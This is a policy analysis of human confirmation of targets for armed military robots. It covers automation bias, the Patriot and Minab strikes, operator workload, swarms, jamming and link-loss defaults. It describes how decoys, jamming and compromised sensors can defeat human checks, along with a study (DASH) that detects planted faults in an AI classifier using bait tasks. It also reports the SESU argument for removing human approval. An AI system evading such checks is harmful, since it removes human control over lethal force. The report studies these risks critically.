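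Kosovo shows that trained crews with good sensors will attack a log on wheels if they see it from far enough away. It doesn't show that software would have done better, because none was tested against them. As with the Lancet strikes in Ukraine, some crews may also have suspected a decoy and bombed it anyway. The crews' main handicap was their view from 15,000 feet, and a soldier who sees only what the robot's camera shows is limited in a similar way.

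### Automation bias

Operators usually see the machine's proposed answer before they confirm a target. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that can result. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong alert or instruction.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid and some with only the instruments. Students with the aid caught about 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students with only the instruments caught 97 per cent of those events. When the aid told students to do something wrong, they obeyed about 65 per cent of the time, although their instruments showed the correct information.

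Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studied operators who retarget Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, a job with many constraints and little time. Her tests of a simple decision aid revealed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the operators' performance. A ready-made recommendation saves time mainly by letting people stop searching, which is risky when the recommendation may be wrong.

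Horowitz and Kahn's survey was much larger. After the practice rounds, each person judged ten more aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds, with parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct, but the results suggest that a brief introduction to AI could make an operator more likely to follow its advice.

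In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could work out the answer from the picture, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the team's statistical model gives about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

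These figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong. If people's first answers were about as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice overturned roughly a tenth of the cadets' right answers and a third of the public's. Training may explain some of the gap, but the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

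The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues counted both groups as rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which probably overstates their distrust. The count seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change, because the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the total expected if every easy round with AI advice counted (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524).

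However, aversion to automation can be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

The aircraft surveys probably make people look more independent of the software than an operator would be, for two reasons. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an operator usually sees the box and the label first. The advice was also wrong at random, so its errors were no more likely on pictures that confused people, but a good decoy confuses both the software and the person.

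An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors from automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An enemy who has worked out how to fool a vehicle could therefore leave it alone for a month, while its operators come to trust it, and use the trick on the day of an attack. Training helps only so far. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a study of airliner cockpits that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

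### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-known military example involves the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for a radar-homing missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

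Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and continued because the organisation's practice was to default to the automated settings. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

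No enemy deceived anyone here. But the crew of a Patriot battery sits in a closed shelter and sees a symbol that the system has drawn and labelled, with no picture of the aircraft, so the operators had little evidence for checking the label they were asked to confirm. They were not solely at fault, since they did roughly what the Army had taught them to do. Kahn and colleagues make a similar argument about AI in general, that an organisation is responsible for the resulting errors if its procedures direct soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

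### Suspicious operators

An army could instead try to train operators to be suspicious. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay et al., 2019) tested suspicion in the setting closest to this report's subject. Thirty-two Air Force officers supervised an uncrewed ground vehicle through eight simulated missions, and in some of them a cyber-attack interfered with the vehicle. A separate program, the "sentinel", was supposed to warn the officers of attacks, but it sometimes missed one or raised a false alarm.

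False alarms did little harm, and 95.3 per cent of the responses to them were highly desirable. Apparently the officers looked, found nothing wrong and carried on. When the system missed an attack and gave no warning, the officers still became more suspicious and looked for more information, which is the ability that the argument from deception relies on. But they found these cases harder, taking longer to respond and varying widely in their decisions. The researchers rated 17.2 per cent of the responses as less desirable and counted 21.9 per cent as over-reliance on the system. With 32 officers, those percentages fit 11 and 14 responses out of 64, so the figures could easily change if the study were repeated.

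Across all the missions, officers who were more suspicious gave slower and poorer responses. Suspicion may not have caused the poor performance, because difficult missions probably produced both. But the result suggests that officers who sense something is wrong also need a quick way to find out what it is.

A second experiment in the review by Barnes and colleagues gives more reason to doubt that a human should approve everything. A simulated robot chose how to respond to pedestrians, and its choices were correct in either 60 or 90 per cent of cases. Some operators had to give permission before it acted, and others had only a veto. Overall, the operators with a veto got the best results. They corrected many of the bad choices and mostly left the good ones alone, while those who had to give permission second-guessed the robot too often when it was reliable.

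The result is a reason not to assume that more human involvement means fewer errors, but it has limited relevance to decisions to fire. The score was the share of correct responses, so it counted all errors equally, while an army that fears killing civilians would weigh some far more heavily than others. The pedestrians also weren't trying to fool the robot. Skilled deception might reduce its reliability to well below 60 per cent, and the people with a veto might not know.

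### The dispute over Minab

In 2026 the debate about human checking moved from laboratories to Congress. On 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the dead at more than 150. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The strike did not involve a ground vehicle, and none of the reported explanations mentions a decoy.

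Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary, lists outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. Erfan's headline is misleading because AI was only one of several reported causes. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The Wall Street Journal had reported in June that nobody acted on an analyst's earlier warning about the data; InoSMI republished that article in Russian.

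It is well established that missiles hit the school and that US forces used Maven to speed up their targeting in this war, but AI's part in this strike remains unclear. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility as of September. The Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished in late October. It is not known how long anyone looked at the target, or whether analysts working from the same old records without Maven would have made the same mistake. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. If he is right, a person confirmed the school as a target and did not catch the mistake.

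Early commentators drew different lessons from the strike. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, treats it as an intelligence failure. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Both can be right. If a database still lists a building as military, software and a hurried officer who both rely on it will agree, but their agreement isn't evidence that the listing is correct.

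Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that a human's approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to step in. Staffing figures give this some support. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If the output really was the same, each person was responsible for about a hundred times as many targets. Software did much of the work that people had done before, but each target is unlikely to have received the same human attention.

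The US command for the Middle East responded to Minab by tightening its procedures and using more AI, this time to verify intelligence. This could help because a program can compare the newest satellite image of every target with the one on file and flag changes such as a new playground, which a small staff would never finish doing by hand. It would help only if the newer images exist and somebody acts on the flags.

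Evidence that AI has made targeting safer is lacking so far. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early uses of Maven in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the system had reduced it. An increase in harm after AI is introduced doesn't prove that AI caused it, because the number and kind of strikes can change at the same time. But it does put the burden of proof on those who say the software protects civilians.

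### When a human check adds information

The evidence supports the claim that people can catch errors a machine misses if they have something the machine lacks, but not the claim that they are generally better than machines at seeing through deception. The worked example of independent errors illustrated the first claim with invented numbers.

A separate view helps an operator most. The Patriot crews had none, and the Kosovo crews had a distant one. A drone's picture from the side, a report from a nearby patrol or a recent photograph of the same field can each contradict the software, while a larger copy of the robot's own video usually can't. The source also has to draw on different underlying data, because at Minab the records themselves were reportedly out of date.

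Operators also need time to use that view. In the ground-vehicle experiment, suspicious officers sought more information and took longer. A ten-second limit on answering may leave enough time to recognise a familiar tank, but it prevents the further checks that make human confirmation worthwhile, such as flying a drone round a suspicious tank.

Training has to include deception. Gay and colleagues point out that military operators normally learn to trust their systems rather than suspect them. Crews could instead practise on decoys that have already fooled the software, mixed with real vehicles so that the crews don't learn to refuse every target. Instructors could also mislabel some targets on purpose and record how often a crew notices.

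None of this will help if refusing targets harms the operator's career. Let *A* be the blame an operator expects for approving a wrong target and *R* the blame for refusing a real one. An operator who wants to minimise blame will approve whenever the chance that the target is real exceeds *A*/(*A* + *R*). If officers blame operators nine times as much for an escaped tank as for a wasted shell, the operator will approve any target with more than a 10 per cent chance of being real. A commander who wants operators to refuse targets they doubt has to accept that some refusals will let a real tank escape, and tell them so before the battle.

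## How many vehicles can one soldier in a network supervise?

A soldier who sends a drone round a doubtful tank may need several minutes to identify it, and any other vehicles the soldier is supervising go unwatched in the meantime. Giving every vehicle its own operator would avoid this, but the robots would then save no labour. Engineers call the number of vehicles that one operator can supervise at once "fan-out". Enemy deception lowers it, and an army that doesn't assign each operator fewer vehicles in response leaves them too little time to judge each target.

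### Four jobs in a networked force

Using an armed robot in a networked force involves at least four human jobs, and one soldier may do several of them.

| Job | What the soldier works from | What the soldier lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driver | Constant video from the vehicle's driving cameras | The sounds, the jolts and the wide view that a crew on board would have |
| Remote gunner | Constant video through the weapon's sight | Most of what lies outside a narrow field of view |
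| Supervisor of several vehicles | Alerts, a map, and video from one vehicle at a time | What happened in front of the vehicle before the alert |
| User of other people's sensor data | A position and a label, perhaps with a picture | Control of the sensor, and often any knowledge of how good the report is |

After the software flags a farmer's tractor, a supervisor may get one picture of it, and an artillery officer who takes the target from the network may get only a red symbol on a map. The network can also give that officer information a remote gunner lacks, such as a radar track or another unit's report, but somebody has to find and read it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) note in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that military staff who try to follow several text chats at once often do worse at their main task.

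Driving and target confirmation compete for an operator's attention because control of an uncrewed vehicle consists of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the vehicle moving properly, the next one navigates, and the outermost manages the mission, which includes watching the sensors and deciding what to do about what they show. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so target confirmation, which belongs to the outermost loop, gets only the attention left over from the inner ones. An operator has to deal with a vehicle that is sliding into a ditch before deciding whether a truck is military.

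### Neglect time, interaction time and waiting

The usual formula for fan-out is:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long, on average, a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level, including the time spent understanding the problem. The fraction is the number of vehicles the operator can leave alone while dealing with one, and the 1 is that one vehicle.

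If each vehicle raises an alert 240 seconds after its last check and each check takes 30 seconds, one operator can supervise 240/30 + 1 = 9 vehicles. Checking the other eight takes 240 seconds, after which the first vehicle needs attention again.

Now the enemy scatters decoys along the route, and each vehicle raises an alert after 80 seconds. The formula gives 80/30 + 1, or about 3.7, so the operator can supervise only three vehicles. The decoys have this effect even if they fool no one, because the operator still spends 30 seconds correctly rejecting each plywood tank.

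If the army leaves all nine vehicles with that operator and each check takes 30 seconds, each vehicle waits 160 seconds for an answer. To keep up, the operator would have to cut each check to 10 seconds (80/10 + 1 = 9). Deception thus uses up the attention needed to detect it, and operators get a third of the time per target when more of the targets are fake. Good decoys take longer to check, and at 60 seconds a check, the operator can supervise only two vehicles.

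Real interaction times vary a lot with the task. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a display for supervising inspection drones, used timings from three pilot studies. Sending a recharged drone back up took the operator about 5 seconds, taking manual control about 38, and replanning a route about 51. Each drone needed attention roughly every 263 seconds. Those figures imply a fan-out of about nine to twelve, but none of the tasks involved deciding whether an object was a fake.

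The basic formula assumes that vehicles ask for help one at a time and that the operator always notices. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding waiting time:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. An operator at the limit of the basic formula is busy all the time. The table adjusts the example for both waiting time and the 70 per cent limit, assuming an average wait of 20 seconds and rounding down to whole vehicles.

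| Assumption | Alert after 240 seconds | Alert after 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 9 | 3 |
| Average wait of 20 seconds | 5 | 2 |
| Operator busy at most 70% of the time | 6 | 2 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences, with one of four kinds of software support. Including waiting lowered the estimated number of drones that one person could handle by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. Problems that the operator had not noticed caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

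The smallest drop, 36 per cent, came with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The percentages are rough because only three people used each kind of software, but the pattern makes sense because a veto lets the operator skip a decision. An army that wants more vehicles per soldier has a reason to move from requiring the operator's permission to allowing a veto, despite the greater risk of wrong shots when the enemy uses decoys.

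Fan-out can also mislead, because a vehicle that overlooks things raises few alerts and so seems to have a long neglect time. *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment* (Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, 2009) describes a driving test at Fort Bliss, Texas, that included this problem. Thirteen soldiers took turns supervising one robot from a moving armoured vehicle. The robot's laser sensor could detect the barrels on the course but not the traffic cones, which were too short. The soldier had to spot the cones, or the robot would drive into them without warning. A well-hidden enemy vehicle presents the same difficulty, and an operator with nine screens is less likely to find it than an operator with one.

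### What the experiments asked operators to decide

Experiments have found limits ranging from one vehicle per operator to more than a hundred. Much of the difference comes from what the operators had to decide.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared nine simulator studies, eight on uncrewed aircraft or missiles and one on air traffic control. The largest number of vehicles one person could control effectively ranged from 1 to 12. It was around four or five where software flew the vehicles and helped with navigation, and a person approved its proposals. Every study that reached eight or more left navigation almost entirely to software. The studies differed in their tasks and standards of success as well as in their levels of automation, so the trend is more useful than any single number. The Fort Knox trial, with four vehicles, was within the usual range, although its operator had only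 one reported alert to deal with.

Of the nine studies, R. D. Dunlap's comes closest to target confirmation. Armed drones proposed targets and routes, and the operator accepted, rejected or replaced each proposal. Dunlap tested four, six and eight drones and settled on four. The proposals were usually right and operators came to accept them automatically, so the drones destroyed more non-targets at higher levels of automation. On this evidence, an operator can keep more vehicles busy than they can check targets for.

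The figure of 12 comes from Cummings and Guerlain, who tested 42 US Navy personnel with 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles. With 16 missiles, the operators' situation awareness and their performance on three measures fell significantly. The operators had to choose which missile in flight could reach a new target in time. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory review, reports that they often picked one that was good enough rather than the best. This is a sensible way to save time when choosing between missiles, but it would be a poor way to identify a target, such as when deciding whether a building is a barracks or a school.

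Even smaller numbers can cause problems. In tests by US Air Force officer Nelson and others, monitoring five simulated drones led to significantly worse performance and a significantly higher workload than monitoring three.

The Army laboratory's own experiments are closer to ground combat, because soldiers in an armoured vehicle may have to run robots while doing another job. In one simulation, participants worked as gunners, looking for targets around their vehicle, and in some conditions also handled a ground robot elsewhere. Gunners with no robot detected an average of 13.6 targets, while those who also drove a robot by remote control detected 9.3, almost a third fewer. The gunners were deciding whether a target was present, and the additional targets they missed while driving the robot made their own vehicle less safe. Chen and colleagues report that giving the robot some autonomy let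 people concentrate on the harder task and step in only when necessary.

In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (Freedy, De Visser and colleagues, 2007), twelve young adults each supervised one simulated armed ground vehicle that had to shoot six attackers, and took over when its targeting or firing failed. They knew that the attackers were enemies, so they were judging the vehicle's competence, not the targets' identity. People who started with the least competent version kept taking manual control more often, even when the vehicle later worked well. If real operators react the same way, an enemy who makes the vehicles perform badly in the first week could cause operators to give them extra attention long after engineers have fixed the fault.

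### A hundred vehicles and one commander

DARPA's OFFSET programme developed swarms of small air and ground robots to help infantry in cities, and held its last field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives a total of more than 300 vehicles, but that combines the swarms of two teams. Adams, Hamell and Walker, who worked on one of the swarms, answer "Yes!" to the question in the title of their 2023 paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

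The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the training village as a model on a table. Before the mission, the team had prepared a plan of "tactics" such as surrounding a building or searching its outside walls. The commander started parts of the plan, added new tactics as information came in, and could let software choose suitable vehicles nearby. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compared this to a quarterback selecting a play. Nobody drove the vehicles individually, which would have been impossible with so many.

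Sensors on the commander's body fed software that estimated workload every five seconds. The software classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. This is impressive for an outdoor swarm whose robots broke down and lost contact. But the team tested only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The software had also been trained on a laboratory task that simulated supervising a single remotely piloted aircraft.

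More importantly for target confirmation, the robots did not have to tell fighters from civilians by their appearance. DARPA had put up printed square codes to represent enemies, civilians, bombs and clues. A robot's camera read a code, and the software looked up its meaning in a table. If the code was read correctly, the commander had nothing to confirm. The commander instead decided where the swarm should go and what it should do there.

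As a swarm grows, the work of confirming targets grows faster than the work of commanding robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on another swarm system, puts the usual limit in earlier work at eight to twelve robots per operator. It explains that sending one command to many robots raises this limit, because the operator's effort then grows more slowly than the swarm. But every flagged object needs its own judgement. If 100 robots each raise one alert an hour and a check takes 30 seconds, the checks take 50 minutes of every hour. The operator is then busy 83 per cent of the time, well past the level at which people start to do worse, even before counting the time needed to command the swarm.

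### When a false report enters the network

A network can give an operator more sensors, which should help if the operator has time to use them. But several reports in the network's shared picture may come from one source. Suppose an enemy breaks into a scout robot's software and makes it report tanks at a farm. The network puts a red symbol on everyone's map. Because of that symbol, the recognition software on a second vehicle gives a warm shape in the barn a higher score. The operator sees that the score and the map agree and approves the shot, although both depend on the same false report.

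An operator who mistakes copies of one report for independent reports can be far too confident that a target is real. If a target is equally likely to be real or false, and real targets produce a certain kind of report four times as often as false ones, one report makes the odds 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance that the target is real. Three independent reports make the odds 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is over 98 per cent. Three copies of the same report leave the chance at 80 per cent, but on a map they can look like three independent reports. A display that shows where each report came from, and which reports share a sensor or a record, would at least let the operator count the independent reports correctly.

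An enemy can sometimes cause false reports without breaking into the network. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots in Military Operations*, consider a platoon that leaves a few robots and listening devices to guard a building it has cleared. They warn that an intelligent enemy could easily fool sensors that only listen. The soldier in charge of the robots would probably still be fighting elsewhere with the platoon, and would have little attention for checking their reports.

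Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, propose a way to detect which members of a team an enemy has taken over. Their simulated team has several ground vehicles with cameras, an AI program that classifies the pictures, a human analyst to whom the program refers uncertain cases, and a command centre. The attacker can feed false data into a vehicle, plant a hidden fault in the AI program, or manipulate the analyst.

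The command centre keeps a trust score for each member, which mostly reflects how often that member's results match everyone else's. When the score drops below 0.3, the centre sends a "bait task" that looks like ordinary work but has a known answer. The centre may tell a vehicle to photograph a planted object, give the AI program a made-up detection, or show the analyst a picture that others have already verified. A member that passes gets its full score back. If it fails, the team reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI program or replaces the analyst.

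The researchers ran 100 simulations of each version of the system. At the highest attack rate, a basic team with no defences succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of missions. The full DASH system did much better, though the paper gives three different figures for its success rate: about 80 per cent in the abstract, 70 in the results and 60 in the conclusions. A separate test, with a moderate attack rate and very vulnerable team members, shows the effect of the bait tasks more clearly. The full system succeeded in over 80 per cent of missions, compared with about 60 per cent without bait tasks. About 65 per cent of the ground vehicles were still compromised in the full system, so much of the protection came from comparing several members' results.

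Wan and colleagues simulated the whole experiment, including the analyst's work. In the main tests, they set the success rate of attacks at 30 per cent against a vehicle, 10 per cent against the AI program and 5 per cent against the analyst. The analyst therefore looks reliable partly because the simulation made people hard to manipulate. The researchers plan trials with real vehicles and operators.

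The published trust formula also seems slow to react. Without other safeguards, the trust score of a new member whose results always disagreed with the others' would take 23 tasks to fall below 0.3. If the member had first agreed with the others on 50 tasks, the fall would take 111 disagreements. An attacker who waits for the right moment may need only one false report. More frequent bait tasks would shorten the delay, but each one given to a human analyst adds a picture to examine and so reduces fan-out.

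DASH's bait tasks and trust scores also address a different problem from decoys. A healthy vehicle that photographs an inflatable tank sends an accurate picture and would pass every bait task. If the AI program and the analyst both call the object a tank, their agreement raises the trust scores of everyone involved. DASH also sends other vehicles to look from different angles, which is more useful against decoys.

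### Redesigning the operator's job

An obvious response to overload is to give the operator a software assistant. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which an assistant called a "robot proxy" helped people plan an exploration task and supervised the less capable robots for them. People with the proxy explored more efficiently and better understood what the robots could do. However, nobody was trying to deceive the participants, and exploration is easier to delegate than deciding whom to shoot.

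Another assistant, tested in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, predicted when the operator would be too busy and recommended changes to the schedule. It did harm because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and failed to notice drones that needed help. Each recommendation was reasonable, but following it sometimes created a new conflict later. An assistant for target confirmation might do better by taking over work such as steering and route planning, so that the operator has more time to look at the target. Its benefit would have to be measured by a reduction in wrong shots, because a lower workload could also mean that the operator has stopped checking.

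Armies can also split the crew, so that one soldier handles movement and another judges targets. The gunnery experiment supports this, since people found more targets when they had no robot to drive. Alban and colleagues cite a comparison of two- and three-person crews in which a soldier who drove and watched the surroundings had a higher mental workload than one who only commanded the vehicle. Neither result shows that a separate target checker is harder to fool, although a soldier who isn't also steering will probably have time for a second look at a target.

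Several checkers could share one queue, as call centre staff do. Suppose that alerts arrive at random, that checks vary in length around an average of 30 seconds, and that each checker is busy 70 per cent of the time. Queueing theory gives an average wait of 70 seconds if each checker has a separate group of vehicles. If two checkers share their alerts, the wait falls to about 29 seconds with no extra staff. However, the next free checker may not know the area, and so may not know, for example, that a local farmer moves his tractor at noon. An army could reduce this problem by sharing alerts only among people who work on the same stretch of ground.

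The US Army is also creating specialists called robotics technicians. Tucker (2026), in *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*, reports the view of the Special Forces' training chief that battlefield autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. No public measurements yet show whether such technicians reduce errors or let operators supervise more vehicles, but they could reduce alerts. If a technician in the field can collect pictures of a new decoy and get the recognition software updated within days, the vehicles stop flagging it. In the earlier example, an update that lengthened the time between alerts from 80 seconds back to 240 would raise fan-out from three to nine, as much as adding two more operators. The gain would last until the enemy built a decoy that the update didn't cover.

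## What should the vehicle do when it cannot get a human answer in time?

An operator supervising nine vehicles may answer too late, and an enemy can jam the signal so the answer never arrives. A vehicle that needs permission to fire then does nothing in front of an armed enemy. Some soldiers and engineers conclude that an army that insists on confirming targets will lose to one that doesn't. Their best-known evidence comes from American simulations that became public in 2020.

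### The SESU simulations

DARPA and the US Army ran a programme called System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU). According to DARPA's *SESU*, it aimed to let a unit of about 200 to 300 soldiers disrupt or delay a far larger enemy with many cheap autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles. Real soldiers commanded simulated swarms in virtual battles. The swarms could organise themselves, find targets and attack them, but a programme expert told an Army conference that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them", the news site Breaking Defense reported in 2020.

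The speakers described three drawbacks of interrupting, one of which is delay. The software has to send an image of the target and wait for a soldier to look at it and press a button, which the expert called "an eternity at machine speed". An armed robot that needs this approval shoots second in a duel with one that doesn't.

Approval also requires a network that works all the time and can carry at least one clear picture of the target, and often video. If the robot can't reach its operator, it can't do anything that needs approval.

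The remaining drawback is tactical, because software that people constantly direct will only do what people can think of. Programs that learn from thousands or millions of simulated games sometimes find good moves that no human had imagined, and a senior Army scientist had seen "very tricky and interesting tactics" emerge this way. This is mainly an argument against steering the swarm, since a soldier who has to approve each shot can still let the software choose which side of the hill to approach from.

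It isn't clear how badly the interrupted units did. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* states that interruptions slowed them so much that they lost to companies with less human involvement. The Breaking Defense report it relied on gives no scores, but quotes the expert's forecast that "we're going to lose" if people slow the AI to human speed. The conference rules kept the speakers anonymous. DARPA now lists the programme as complete but gives no results, and no data seem to have appeared elsewhere. Outsiders therefore can't check how many battles the soldiers fought, how long they took to answer, or why they interrupted.

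According to Breaking Defense, the simulation was also "radically simplified", and the software could recognise targets in a way it could not in the real world. If software never mistakes a bus for a tank, a human check of its targets has no errors to catch and can only waste time. A fair test would include decoys and civilians and count wrong shots in the score. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that SESU did this.

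A wargame by the research organisation RAND is better documented. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a commercial tabletop game adapted so that an American company with robotic combat vehicles could fight a Russian one. The players found that remotely operated robots had easily exploited weaknesses that fully autonomous and crewed vehicles did not share. According to an account of the game reposted by Charter 97, this was because the remotely operated robots needed a clear, unjammed line of sight to the operator.

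The participants played only two games, and the researchers wrote the effects of jamming into the rules, so the outcome partly reflects the researchers' assumptions. RAND also compared remote control with full autonomy, whereas at Fort Knox software drove and a person only approved the shot. A vehicle of that kind can still drive behind a wall when its link fails, so the robots' poor performance under remote control is weak evidence of how much a confirmation requirement alone would hurt performance.

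### What jamming does to a request for approval

A vehicle's request for approval is much larger than the operator's reply. The request includes a picture, which might take up 800,000 bits as a compressed still, while a yes or no needs perhaps 1,000 bits even with a target number, a time and a digital signature.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the receiver is listening to. In theory, the most a radio link can carry is:

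bits per second = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. If the bandwidth is 1 megahertz and the signal is as strong as the noise, the limit is 1 million bits per second, and the picture takes 0.8 seconds. If a jammer makes the noise a hundred times stronger, the limit drops to about 14,000. The picture now takes almost a minute, while the answer still takes less than a tenth of a second. Real radios do worse than this limit, but the two messages differ in the same way.

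A jammed link may still carry a label and confidence score, such as "tank, 0.87", and the operator's approval, but not the picture the operator needs to judge the target. An operator in a hurry could approve the label alone, and the log would still record a human confirmation. Designers can prevent this by disabling the approval button until a recent picture has arrived. They can also make each approval expire after a few seconds, so that the vehicle does not act on a delayed "yes" after the tank has driven behind a barn and a tractor has come out.

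Ground vehicles lose their links more easily than aircraft, partly because hills, buildings and trees get in the way. Even over flat ground, the signal weakens faster with distance, because the wave that bounces off the ground partly cancels the direct one. Doubling the distance to an aircraft in clear view cuts the signal to a quarter. Between two antennas a couple of metres above the ground and more than a few hundred metres apart, it cuts the signal to roughly a sixteenth. An enemy jammer on a drone has the same advantage as an aircraft, so its noise fades more slowly with distance than the operator's signal does.

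Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* reports that the Army found in California in 2024 that soldiers had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of their robots in open country, and within about 500 metres near trees or buildings. Five soldiers controlled two robots from a vehicle within range of enemy cannon and anti-tank missiles. Yet the Army had been experimenting with robots and drones to extend a platoon's reach from 500 metres to 5 kilometres, according to Breaking Defense (2019).

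Links also fail without jamming. A former Marine who drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan writes in the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that losing line of sight around buildings and ditches was his team's most common cause of mission failure. When it happened, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

Every remedy so far has a weakness. An enemy can't jam a fibre-optic cable, but RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the cable limits the robot's range and that shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. When a Ukrainian government technology incubator tried cables on seven models of ground robot, the robots resisted jamming but stalled when debris and vegetation snagged the cable, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025). Satellite terminals have trouble under trees, and heavy jamming can cut them off, a source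 told CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*. That source's unit uses a delivery robot that switches automatically among 16 connection points.

Confirming a target takes much less bandwidth than driving the vehicle remotely. According to the Modern War Institute article, Starlink sometimes gives Ukrainian operators only 10 megabits per second, which makes for poor video. The same connection could send the still picture in the example in under a tenth of a second. An army that automates driving can therefore still have a human decide whether to fire when the link is too poor for remote control, but not when there is no link.

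### Four defaults

When a vehicle loses its link, it will do something even if engineers haven't chosen what. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that a robot without its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state.

A good design first finds out why there is no answer. The operator's station can send a short signal every second to show that the link works. If the signal is arriving but the operator is busy, the network can pass the request to someone else. If the signal stops, the vehicle needs a default, and the main candidates are these four:

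| Default | How an enemy can exploit it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Jam the link, then drive past the vehicle or destroy it | Real targets escape, and nearby soldiers lose the vehicle's gun |
| Withdraw | Jam the link to clear a position without a fight | The army gives up ground and its view of that ground |
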